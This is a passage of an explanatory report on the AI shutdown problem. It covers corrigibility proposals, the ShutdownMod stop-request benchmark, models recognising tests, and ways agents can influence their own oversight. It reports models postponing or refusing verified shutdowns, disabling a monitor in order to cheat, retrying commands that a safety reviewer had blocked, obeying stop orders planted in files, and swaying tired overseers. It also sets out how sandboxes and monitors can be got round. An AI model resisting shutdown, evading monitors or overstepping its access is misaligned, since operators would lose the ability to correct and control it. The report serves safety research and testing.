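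But the bonus also removes any reason to keep the switch working. Suppose the agent can save a little memory by deleting its shutdown routine. If somebody then pressed the button, the agent would keep working, and the best available shutdown score might be −1,000. The bonus θ would then rise to 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100, keeping the total at 100, so the agent deletes the routine to save the memory. Arbital credits this objection to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. Fixing θ at 90 would prevent the cancellation, but the agent would then disapprove of later versions of itself that calculated a different θ, giving it a new reason to tamper with its code.

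Another idea is to have the agent act as if the chance of a button press were always 25%, so that it has no reason to try to change that chance. Arbital uses a lottery ticket to show how this goes wrong. The agent buys a ticket and commits to pressing its own button if and only if the ticket loses. The button then stays unpressed only when the ticket wins. Because the agent always gives the unpressed cases a weight of 75%, it behaves as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

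Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal had yet been shown to meet all their conditions.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried to give the agent a positive reason to keep its switch. The agent's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are, so the human's decision to press the switch is useful evidence about them.

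The agent is considering one action, whose value to the human is *U*. Only the human knows *U*. The agent can act at once, bypassing the human; propose the action and wait; or switch itself off, which is worth zero. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the agent off.

Suppose the invoice agent could pay a new supplier early for a discount. It estimates an 80% chance that paying is worth +10 to the company and a 20% chance that the supplier is a fraud and paying is worth −20. A human who never made mistakes would allow the payment in the first case and block it in the second.

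| Agent's choice | Payment is good (80%) | Payment is bad (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at once | 10 | −20 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Propose and wait | 10 | 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is worth 8 and paying at once only 4, so the agent wants the switch to work. In general, the advantage of waiting for a perfect human over the next best choice is the smaller of two amounts:

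- the expected gain from good actions, which the agent would lose by switching itself off (here 0.8 × 10 = 8)
- the expected loss from bad actions, which it would suffer by acting at once (here 0.2 × 20 = 4)

Neither amount can be negative, so waiting for a perfect human is never worse than the alternatives. If the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard result in decision theory that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off in expectation.

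The result depends on a link between the switch being pressed and the action's value. If lightning disables the agent half the time, whether the payment is good or bad, waiting is worth only half of 4, or 2, so the agent does better to protect itself and pay at once.

### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the human decides wrongly with probability *e*, whichever kind of payment it is. A good payment goes through with probability 1 − *e*, and a bad one with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth

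0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*

This is more than 4 only while *e* is below one third. If the human errs more often than that, the agent will calculate that it serves the human better by bypassing the switch.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows different error rates for good and bad actions and any beliefs about their value. (The formula in its main theorem has the wrong probability in one term, but the proof has the right one.) The kind of error matters a lot. A careless manager who approves every good payment and half the bad ones makes waiting worth 8 − 2 = 6, so the agent still waits. An overcautious manager who blocks every bad payment and half the good ones makes waiting worth only 4, the same as paying at once. In this example, a few more needless refusals would make the agent prefer to bypass the manager.

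People may also err less when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a human who allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718… and a larger β means a less reliable human. If β is 5, the human allows the good payment 88% of the time and the bad one only 2% of the time, so waiting is worth about 7. They also derive a formula for an agent whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is

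σ² × *R* − |μ| × *C*

where *R* is how steeply the human's chance of allowing an action rises with its value, on average, and *C* is the chance that the human overrules the agent's best guess. So the agent has more reason to wait when it is unsure and the human's choices track the value of the action. It has less reason when it has a strong opinion and expects to be overruled.

### The agent that is certain

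If the agent is certain that the payment is worth +10, acting at once is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10 × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the probability that the human wrongly blocks the payment. The two are equal only if *e* is zero, so any chance of error gives the agent a reason to bypass the switch.

Near-certainty has almost the same effect. Let *q* be the probability that the agent assigns to the payment being good. Paying at once is worth 30*q* − 20. If the human errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 11*q* − 2, so the agent does better to wait only while *q* is below about 95%. With a 1% error rate, the limit is about 99.5%. An agent that keeps learning what people want will therefore have less and less reason to wait for them. The agent's confidence can also exceed these limits when it is wrong. If a fraudster's forged records have made it 99% sure that a supplier is genuine, it will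 bypass a manager who errs 10% of the time, just when the company most needs the manager.

Sometimes the agent should ignore the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off-switch. But the formula provides no way to check whether the agent is right to judge a particular person unfit to use the switch.

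Making the agent artificially unsure doesn't solve this either. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less able to propose good actions, and the loss grew with the number of actions available.

The game also covers only one decision, and the human's response is the agent's only source of new information. If the agent had other sources, it might disable the switch, collect the information and then decide. The game also assumes that the agent already wants what the human wants. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) calls giving an agent such goals a difficult open problem. An agent that scores points only for paid invoices learns nothing relevant to its goal from a manager's disapproval.

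### Learning preferences from examples

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, show where the agent's uncertainty could come from. The human first sends the agent a set of choices, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto. The agent uses these to estimate the human's tastes, then decides whether to try a new recipe, leave things as they are or ask. Wängberg and colleagues model an irrational person as someone who tries to get the worst outcome. Benavoli and colleagues object to this and instead model a person who makes random errors. The main results still hold. Asking is never worse than the alternatives if the human is perfectly rational, but an agent with no uncertainty never does best by asking a human who makes errors.

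Benavoli and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations in which an agent received 30 error-prone human choices. The agent never asked the human when it kept only a single best estimate of the human's tastes, as an ordinary neural network would. It sometimes asked when it kept track of its uncertainty. They conclude that developers shouldn't build such systems from models that ignore uncertainty, because these risk disabling their own off-switch. This goes further than what they prove, because they count any decision not to ask as disabling the switch, but an agent could try a new recipe without asking and still stop when told.

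Their most practical result is that if each question carries a penalty, an agent with no uncertainty does better by not asking, even when the human is perfect. In the supplier example, waiting for a perfect human is worth 8 and paying at once is worth 4, so the agent stops asking once the penalty exceeds 4. A company that rates its invoice agent on speed penalizes every question, which gives the agent a reason to avoid asking its managers.

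### Thornley's theorems

Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* returns to an agent whose goal may have nothing to do with what people want. The agent has a button that shuts it down immediately. If the button always worked and stayed under human control, people could always shut the agent down. The difficulty is designing a useful agent that leaves the button working and under human control.

The first theorem concerns an agent that can change the chance of a press. If it prefers what would happen with the button unpressed, it will try to prevent the press, and if it prefers what would happen after a press, it will try to cause one. Suppose the unpressed outcome is worth 10, the pressed outcome is worth 2, and there is a 50% chance that someone presses the button. Leaving the button alone is worth 6. If the agent can cut the chance of a press to 10%, tampering is worth 9.2. Thorstad lists the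 theorem's six assumptions, which in plain words are:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it likes *X* at least as much as *Y*, and *Y* at least as much as *Z*, it likes *X* at least as much as *Z*.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better result.
- It doesn't mind if probability shifts between results it considers equally good.
- It plans by predicting what it would choose later and working backwards.
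- It cares about the results of tampering with the button, but not about the tampering itself.

The theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference between the pressed and unpressed outcomes. Such an agent is hard to build because, by Thornley's second theorem, an agent that discriminates between outcomes well enough to be useful will often prefer one state of the button to the other. Suppose the agent considers shutting down exactly as good as staying on and paying 10 invoices, and exactly as good as staying on and paying 50. It must then consider paying 10 invoices as good as paying 50, so it has no reason to do its job.

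Thornley's solution is to allow a *preferential gap*, which is a lack of preference that remains when one option improves slightly. Someone may have no preference between a career in music and one in medicine, and still have none after the hospital offers another 100 euros a year. If they had valued the two careers exactly equally, the extra money would have decided the choice. An agent can have a gap between shutting down and paying 10 invoices, and another between shutting down and paying 50, and still prefer paying 50 to paying 10. That preference would be inconsistent if the agent valued shutting down exactly as much as each of the other two options.

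The proposal is that an agent should have preferences between two *trajectories* (complete courses of events) only when shutdown comes at the same time in both. If the agent will run until 5 p.m. either way, it prefers paying 50 invoices to paying 10. It has no preference between running until noon and running until 5 p.m., however many invoices it would pay in each case. It should therefore have no reason to pay fewer invoices in order to change when it is shut down. The DReST training method is designed to give agents these preferences.

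Thorstad objects that people often want an agent to care how long it runs. Suppose an agent in a simple game can collect one coin in two steps, or press a button that extends the game to five steps and collect 100. An ordinary agent extends the game. An agent that chooses evenly between the two lengths collects 50.5 coins on average, and the loss grows with the number of coins available in the longer game. This loss is real, but it affects only decisions that change when the agent shuts down. The agent can still prefer a slow, careful check of an invoice to a quick one, as long as it will run until 5 p.m. in both cases. Its operators would decide whether it should keep running overnight to finish an urgent batch.

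Another problem, which Hudson raises, is that the agent judges each trajectory length separately, so it treats even a tiny chance of continuing to run after a shutdown command as if it were certain. It may therefore plan for a longer future that almost certainly won't happen.

### Thorstad's narrower problem

Thorstad also questions how much of the shutdown problem needs solving. If the worry is that AI could destroy humanity, an agent must accept shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. That worry does not cover whether it resists in harmless situations. Thorstad drops the rule that an agent must not cause its own shutdown, since an agent about to cause a disaster should perhaps encourage people to stop it.

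In this narrower setting, Thornley's first theorem omits the effect of a shutdown request, because it describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat the disgusting thing in its mouth but drops it when told to. A request can change an agent's choice in two ways. It is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, as in the off-switch game. It also makes carrying on disobedient, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will mind that, which contradicts the sixth assumption.

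Thorstad makes a related criticism of a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. The theorem assumes that an agent is equally likely to end up with any goal that fits its behaviour in training. In a new situation with one way to shut down and many ways to carry on, most of those goals favour carrying on. Thorstad replies that trained models generalise. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it didn't encounter one in training.

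These are good reasons not to treat the theorems as proof that advanced AI will resist shutdown in an emergency, but they are less reassuring to someone who has to build an off-switch. The dog obeys because its training worked, and operators need the switch most when an agent's training has failed. Most stops also don't involve a threat to humanity's survival. Thorstad's version of the problem doesn't cover, for example, stopping an invoice agent that is about to lose its company 40,000 euros.

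### Three recent designs

Three newer proposals try to make an agent accept being stopped without first fully solving the problem of giving it good goals. Hudson changes how the agent earns reward. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) ranks the stop command above every other goal. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) makes shutdown the agent's main goal.

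| Design | Why the agent accepts a stop | What the designer must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Hudson's corrigibility transformation | Refusing earns no extra reward, and accepting earns a small bonus | The agent predicts rewards well, and blocking a stop always costs it something |
| Benavoli and colleagues' lexical priority | It compares obedience first and looks at its task only to break a tie | The command is clear, and the agent can't influence whether it comes |
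| Conitzer's shutdown goal | Shutdown is what it is trying to achieve | Designers foresee every dangerous ability, and abilities grow gradually |

#### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson's example is a robot on a grid that must cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. A button on a longer route disables the requests. Hudson first lets the robot refuse any request without penalty, so it has no reason to take the longer route. Hudson then removes the reason to refuse by giving each action the total reward the robot could expect from that action if it refused all requests, whether or not it actually refuses. Accepting a request earns a small additional bonus, δ.

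Suppose the direct route is worth 10 if the robot refuses requests and 6 if it accepts them, the longer route is worth 9 either way, and δ is 0.1.

| Action | Original value | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept requests | 6 | 10.1 |
| Longer route, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Longer route, accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The robot's best choice is now to go straight to the target and accept a shutdown on the way. It receives the whole reward when it chooses the action, before carrying it out, and gives no weight to later rewards, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal. Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal that doesn't value keeping the agent's goals the same. As long as nobody requests a change, the agent performs as well as before, and no other goal that leads an agent to accept changes would make it perform better.

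The proofs assume that the agent's actions, not its hidden goals, determine what happens. The agent must also accurately predict the reward it would have received for refusing a request, so it has to refuse some requests during training. Designers must attach at least a small penalty to blocking requests, because otherwise nothing discourages the agent from doing so. To cover any new agents the system builds, they also need a list of the actions that would create an agent that resists correction.

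Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, using instructions alone. The models were given programming tests that they could pass only by cheating, and were told that a monitor would shut them down if it detected the intention to cheat. They disabled the monitor 73% of the time when the instructions mentioned that they could. When the instructions gave them the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%, but they still tried to cheat 92% of the time. The transformation makes an agent accept correction but doesn't improve its initial goal, and whoever controls the correction channel can give it a worse one.

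The agent also plans as if no stop will take effect, so it won't prepare for a shutdown unless its original goal rewards preparation. The warehouse robot that holds a fragile box at 1:59 a.m. behaves the same way.

#### Putting the stop command first

Benavoli and colleagues begin with a simpler remedy, a bonus γ for obeying the human's order, whether to shut down or to keep running. The bonus has to exceed anything the agent could gain by disobeying. If each invoice is worth 1 and γ is 1,000, an agent with 1,001 invoices left will ignore a shutdown command. Since the list of tasks can always get longer, no finite bonus is large enough. An infinite bonus also fails, because infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 50, so the agent would have no reason to pay 50 invoices rather than 10.

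They therefore give the agent two separate scores. The first records whether the agent obeyed. The second measures how well it did the task, and matters only between options with equal first scores. No number of paid invoices can then outweigh a shutdown command, and an obedient agent still prefers paying 50 invoices to paying 10.

Benavoli and colleagues warn against leaving an agent to learn this ranking from examples of people's choices. If the examples don't record whether anyone had ordered a stop, the agent will learn whichever outcome was more common. They recommend building in the first score and letting the agent learn only the second, but leave open how to do this in a real system. Telling a language model that shutdown comes first doesn't by itself create a strict ranking, because the instruction is just more input that influences the model's output.

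A strict ranking also works badly under uncertainty. An agent that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive, because every journey carries a tiny risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues argue that a shutdown command is clearer and its effects are easier to predict. But if testing its switch again would make the agent's obedience even slightly more reliable, a strict ranking would put that test ahead of every invoice, so the agent might spend all day testing the switch.

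The model also treats the command as fixed, though in practice an agent may be able to affect whether it comes. Obeying earns the same first score whether the order is to stop or to carry on, so the task score breaks the tie. An agent with unpaid invoices therefore scores higher if the manager never orders a stop, and it could obey every command while hiding problems that would lead to a stop order. Ranking obedience first doesn't prevent this, so it doesn't meet Soares and colleagues' condition that the agent should have no incentive to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed.

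#### Making shutdown the goal

Conitzer proposes giving an agent the main goal of shutting down quickly and without disturbing anything, and a secondary goal of doing useful work if it can't shut down. Goldstein and Robinson made a similar proposal earlier in *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024). The agent works inside two nested sandboxes that limit what it can reach, with a shutdown button between them. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that an agent with any dangerous ability can break out of it and press the button. The outer one is as strong as possible. An agent too weak to escape the inner sandbox does useful work.

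For example, the designers could set up a public web page that shuts the agent down as soon as anyone visits it, and tell the agent the address. If the agent gains unrestricted access to the internet, or learns to talk a person into visiting pages for it, using that page is the easiest way to reach its goal.

Conitzer shows informally that developers who use this method will never create a dangerous agent if four assumptions hold:

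- For every dangerous level of ability, there is a lower level that is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an agent between those two levels before they build a more capable one.
- That agent presses the button as soon as it can.
- The developers then stop building stronger agents.

Suppose an agent's persuasion skill is enough to reach the button at level 5 and becomes dangerous at level 8. An agent at level 6 would shut itself down, which would warn its developers. If the next model jumps from level 4 to level 9, the developers get no warning, and the new model might choose a worse way to shut itself down. The fourth assumption may be harder to satisfy, because a company whose agent keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox until the shutdowns stop.

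The third assumption can fail even if the agent understands its instructions. If earlier training taught it to complete every objective, it might postpone the shutdown until it has finished its secondary task. It might also create other agents to keep it off, or help similar agents reach their buttons, hoping they would do the same for it. A long-running agent might find a way out only after people have come to depend on it. Conitzer therefore recommends escape puzzles that an agent solves either at once or never.

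Conitzer intends the shutdown goal as a backup for other safety methods. Hudson's method could perhaps shape the agent's secondary goal. Combining the shutdown goal with Benavoli and colleagues' ranking would be harder, because Conitzer's agent should cause its own shutdown as soon as it can, while theirs must never do so when the human wants it to keep running.

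## Testing whether AI models stop when told

Developers have to test whether a particular language model will stop when told to halfway through a job, because theorems about ideal agents don't settle the question. Earlier experiments found that some models interfere with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. But tests built around a few special scenarios may not predict how models behave in other work. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to turn almost any recorded task into a test of whether a model obeys a stop request.

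### How ShutdownMod works

A test has five steps:

1. The testers record an agent working on a task, or take an existing recording. It contains the instructions, the model's replies and the results from its tools.
2. They cut the recording at a chosen point and discard the rest.
3. They insert a stop request as the next thing the model reads.
4. The model replies. It can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for a check of the request's signature. If it asks for the check, it receives the result and can reply once more.
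5. A program scores the outcome by fixed rules.

Testers might take a recording of the invoice agent making fifty payments, cut it off after the twentieth, insert "Stop now, please", and see whether the agent stops or proposes payment 21 in its next reply.

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. The model's instructions identify the trusted operator's key before the stop request arrives. The signature covers the text of the request, the task it applies to and when it was issued. A controller outside the task environment checks the signature, so an agent can't pass the check by writing "verified" itself. The model may also stop without asking for a check.

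Biyani and colleagues tested seven models on 50 real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, 50 difficult command-line jobs from Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents from SWE-chat. They used six stop requests: a plain order, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production incident, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task, and a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget of tokens (units of text). They tested each combination of model, task and request at ten cutting points, for a total of 7 × 150 × 6 × 10 = 63,000 trials.

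### How often the models carried on

A reply counted as non-compliant if it postponed the shutdown, refused it or continued the task.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% |
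| Fable 5 | 0.07% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

Most models nearly always complied, but these percentages exclude replies that neither stopped nor did any work, such as empty or malformed ones. On Terminal-Bench 2, 90.3% of replies contained a valid stop command. If an agent's program shuts down only when the model issues that command, the relevant failure rate on that benchmark is 9.7%, not 3.6%.

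The wording and timing of the request made a large difference for some models. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen carried on after 27% of production-incident requests but only 2% of task cancellations. Its rate also fell from 22% when the request came in the first tenth of the recording to 3% in the last tenth. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's rate rose from 1.6% to 6.1% between the same two points. A test with one wording at one moment could have made either model look much better or worse. Comparisons between the three sets are less certain, because their interfaces and scoring rules also differed.

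In about 300 trials, a model asked for the signature check, learned that the request was genuine, and still didn't stop. On SWE-chat, such cases made up 61% of all non-compliance. Kimi, for example, verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

Some of these failures look more like mistakes than resistance. On SWE-chat, Qwen did worst on the plain order to stop, failing to comply 18% of the time. In nearly half of the explained failures on that request, almost all of them Qwen's, the model accepted the order but issued the "postpone" command without asking for more time. Whether a failure is a mistake or resistance matters to someone retraining the model, but either way a program that waits for the stop command would have kept running.

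### Stated reasons

Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to sort the explanations in the non-compliant replies. On SWE-bench, 52% of these replies gave no reason. On Terminal-Bench 2, the most common reason, at 39%, was that the request looked suspicious. Most of those replies came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check in these cases. On SWE-chat, 26% prioritized the task. A few replies treated the stop request as a deadline. For example, after the token-budget warning, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

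A model can give a plausible reason that had no influence on its choice, so changing the circumstances is a better way to find the real cause. If Qwen carries on because it is suspicious of the request, proof that the request is genuine should make it stop. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen carried on in 1.8% of trials with a successful check and in 28.7% of the rest. That fits the explanation, but Qwen chose when to check, and it may have checked mainly when it was already likely to stop. Testers could settle this by showing the result of the check automatically in a random half of the trials.

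### Why a stop request needs authentication

The testers also ran the six requests as plain text, with no trusted operator and no signature, using one cutting point for each pairing of task and request. In another test, they planted the overseer's emergency halt in files and database results that the agent read while working. An agent should ignore a planted request, because anyone who can edit a file could have written it.

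The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2. Every reply without a valid stop command counts as a failure to stop, so the signed and unsigned figures are comparable.

| Model | Failed to stop, signed request | Failed to stop, unsigned request | Obeyed a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
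| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Biyani and colleagues report that Fable 5's non-compliance rose from 0% to 23% without signatures. But the 0% excludes the 6.1% of replies that neither stopped nor did any work, while the 23% includes all such replies. Counting them in both figures gives a rise from 6.1% to 23%, which is still large. Half of Fable 5's unsigned failures came from the token-budget warning alone. DeepSeek's non-compliance was lower without signatures, possibly because the signed version had a more complicated reply format that was easier to get wrong.

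Without signatures, the models that best resisted planted stop requests, Qwen and Fable 5, often ignored genuine ones too. Gemini rarely ignored a genuine request but obeyed most of the planted ones. Either failure would hurt a company that uses an invoice agent. If the agent obeys any text that looks like a stop order, a supplier can halt everyone's payments by printing one on an invoice. If the company trains the agent to ignore such text, the agent may also ignore the manager. A stop request therefore needs proof of its origin that nobody can forge by editing the data.

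The experiment doesn't show that signatures solve both problems. The planted requests appeared only in runs without the signature check, and every completed check in the signed benchmark runs confirmed a genuine request, so the experiment didn't test how the models treat a forged signature. GPT-5.6-Sol stopped in 99.7% of the signed Terminal-Bench trials but asked for a check in only 7%, and a model that stops without checking will probably stop for a forgery too. The planted requests also used the wording that models obeyed most readily in the unsigned runs. With only 32 attempts per model, the difference between Grok's 15 and GPT-5.6-Sol's 12 could be due to chance.

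It is safer for the agent's program to check the signature and end the run itself, whatever the model replies. The program should also reject a signature that is too old or belongs to another task, so that nobody can reuse an earlier stop order. Planted text could still persuade the model to stop on its own, so the program should report any stop that nobody ordered.

Permission to continue needs the same proof. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, observed Astra asking for permission before certain actions in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Astra sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, in some cases after its written reasoning had identified them as automated.

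### A test for the invoice agent

A company can apply ShutdownMod's approach to recordings of its own agent. The recordings should cover many different tasks, including ordinary payments, disputed invoices and corrections to the ledger. The company should cut them at random points and also at awkward ones, such as just after a payment has gone out but before the agent has recorded it. The requests to stop should include the words managers use, because a model that obeys "cease all task activity" may respond differently to "hang on, leave those for now".

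The scoring has to include cases where the model keeps working without saying that it is refusing to stop. On SWE-bench, only 17% of non-compliant replies contained an explicit refusal or postponement, and most of the others issued the next command. A monitor that searches for the word "refuse" would miss those replies. The company should record at least four outcomes separately: a valid stop, an explicit refusal or delay, continued work, and a reply that does nothing. It should also plant false stop requests in invoices and emails and count how often the agent obeys them.

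These trials measure the model's compliance. To test whether the program can stop the agent without the model's cooperation, the company can replace the model with a simple script that answers every message by proposing another payment. The tester starts the agent with a test bank account, orders a stop, and checks that no further payment arrives, that the queue is empty, and that nothing restarts the agent overnight. If the program passes, a disobedient model shouldn't be able to get past the stop just by proposing payments. The test doesn't cover what a model could do with access to the program's files or settings.

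The company should also test what happens after a refusal, since an agent may try another route. OpenAI started test runs just after a second AI model, acting as a safety reviewer, had blocked an action. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning or an access error in the working environment, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. A low rate after one kind of obstacle therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate after another.

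### What zero failures can prove

Fable 5 had no non-compliant replies in 3,000 signed trials on Terminal-Bench 2. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model stops every time in 3,000 independent trials, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%, because a model with that failure rate would have about a 5% chance of passing them all. The usual shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials to get this upper limit. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 independent trials without a failure.

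But the 3,000 trials used only 50 tasks, with 60 trials on each. If the outcome depended entirely on the task, repeating a task would add no information, and the tester would have only 50 useful observations. Zero failures in 50 would show only that the model fails on fewer than about 5.8% of such tasks.

The truth is probably somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as

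*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the number of trials per task and ρ measures how alike the outcomes on one task are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Even if ρ is only 0.1, the 3,000 trials are worth about 435 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to 0.7%. New tasks therefore usually add more information than further repeats of old ones.

Biyani and colleagues calculated their margins of error by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole tasks from their results. This accounts for the similarity between trials on the same task, but it doesn't work when there are no failures, because every sample then contains only zeros. Fable 5 therefore gets a range of 0% to 0%, which they warn doesn't establish that the risk is zero. In reporting its own results for Astra, OpenAI similarly warns that a test without failures doesn't show that the model will respect every restriction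 elsewhere.

Even a true failure rate of 0.1% may be too high for a large operator. If a company sends a stop order to 1,000 agents, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of ignoring it, there is a 63% chance that at least one carries on. If the agents all run the same model and receive the same order, they may also fail at the same time, so a year without failures doesn't rule out a day when many agents ignore the order.

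### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, which would make the measured failure rate too low. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always stops in those, but ignores 10% of the stop requests that it takes to be real. Testers would measure a failure rate of 1%, a tenth of the rate in real use. More trials of the same kind would reduce the random error in this estimate but would not correct the bias.

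Models now commonly show signs of recognising that they are being tested. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with Astra and found that the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them. The figure was 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such signs in 41% to 51% of its Astra samples, depending on how much reasoning the model did. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reported still more signs of awareness in the successor it released in November.

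Testers can repeat their analysis without the trials in which a model wrote that it might be being tested. When OpenAI did this, Astra had 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor, compared with 53% fewer across all trials. These written suspicions are therefore less likely to explain the improvement, but the check can't rule out that the model recognized tests without writing so.

Realistic tests are harder to recognise. Biyani and colleagues had two other models rate, from 0 to 1, how likely each transcript was to come from a test. With the stop request included, the two benchmarks averaged about 0.95 and 0.98, and SWE-chat averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same models gave to transcripts of real use in a separate collection. But SWE-chat had scored 0.43 before the stop request, so the request and the reply made the sessions look much more like tests.

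On SWE-chat, transcripts scored lower when the stop request came late (0.74) than when it came early (0.85), perhaps because the judges read more ordinary work first. These scores reflect outside judges' opinions, and the tested model may have noticed other clues. Still, they suggest that a company should use recordings of its own agent's work and place many stop requests late.

### From replayed tasks to live ones

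ShutdownMod never stopped a running agent. It blocked every task command and counted a stop as soon as the model issued the stop command. On the two benchmarks, each trial also ended after one reply, or two if the model asked for a signature check. The SWE-chat replays could run slightly longer, but the model's first stop, postponement or refusal decided the score. A live agent that agrees to stop may have left a background job running, and one that continues for one step might stop when told again.

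The model also cannot influence whether the request arrives in the replay. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulates its operator into never ordering a shutdown would get a perfect score. The trials cover only software work and goals given in the model's instructions. A model that had picked up some other goal in training might resist more.

For the invoice agent, a live test would use the real program with a copy of the ledger and a test bank. A tester would order the agent to stop at random moments, measure the time from each order to the last payment, and count any effects after the order. The tester should first confirm that the copy has no connection to real accounts, since Anthropic has investigated cybersecurity tests in which Claude models got into real outside systems.

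After that, the company can hold occasional stop drills on the working system, much as a plant operator proof-tests a valve. The drills should include the people as well as the software. OpenAI's internal monitoring, for example, pages staff who can stop a model's work, so how long a stop takes depends partly on how quickly someone answers. A drill at three in the morning would measure that delay, which can't be measured by replaying transcripts.

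## Checking whether the controlled system can influence its own boundary

Because a stop drill begins with someone ordering a stop, it can't show whether the agent would have kept that person from giving the order, or whether the check that should have raised the alarm relied on data the agent had written. If the agent can influence the boundary's inputs, code, permissions or operators, the boundary is less independent.

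A system can influence its boundary without intending to. If a tank controller recalibrates its own gauge after every fill, the level it treats as "full" can rise by a few millimetres a week. A reviewer can therefore start by listing everything the boundary check relies on that the system can change, and consider motives later.

### Where influence gets in

An agent that can edit the supplier list can get its own payments approved, so the records are the obvious place to look. Indirect editing is easier to overlook. If the agent emails a clerk and the clerk updates the list, Fernandez would class the edit as an outside change, and the payment boundary never checks it.

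The check's configuration needs the same scrutiny. A payment limit of 10,000 euros doesn't constrain an agent that can raise it to 100,000 by editing a settings file on its own machine. On the tank, a tuning routine might raise the alarm level whenever the alarm sounds too often. The designer should find out who or what can change each setting, and whether the check still refuses when its settings are missing.

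The person who approves an agent's action may know only what the agent reports. If a manager reads the agent's summary of an invoice instead of the invoice itself, the agent's wording affects the decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how training can make this worse. Tired overseers approve fluent explanations quickly, and if developers treat those approvals as success, training rewards confident summaries that are easy to skim. In exercises that Perez cites, evaluators' growing trust and inattention helped models undermine human oversight as much as the models' own skill did.

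New routes to the same effect can appear after the designer has listed the existing ones. The invoice agent may get a new tool for ordering office supplies, or permission to delegate work to a second agent with its own credentials. Someone may connect the tank to a neighbouring one through a valve that the overfill protection doesn't control. A list of routes is therefore valid only for the installation as it was when someone last checked it.

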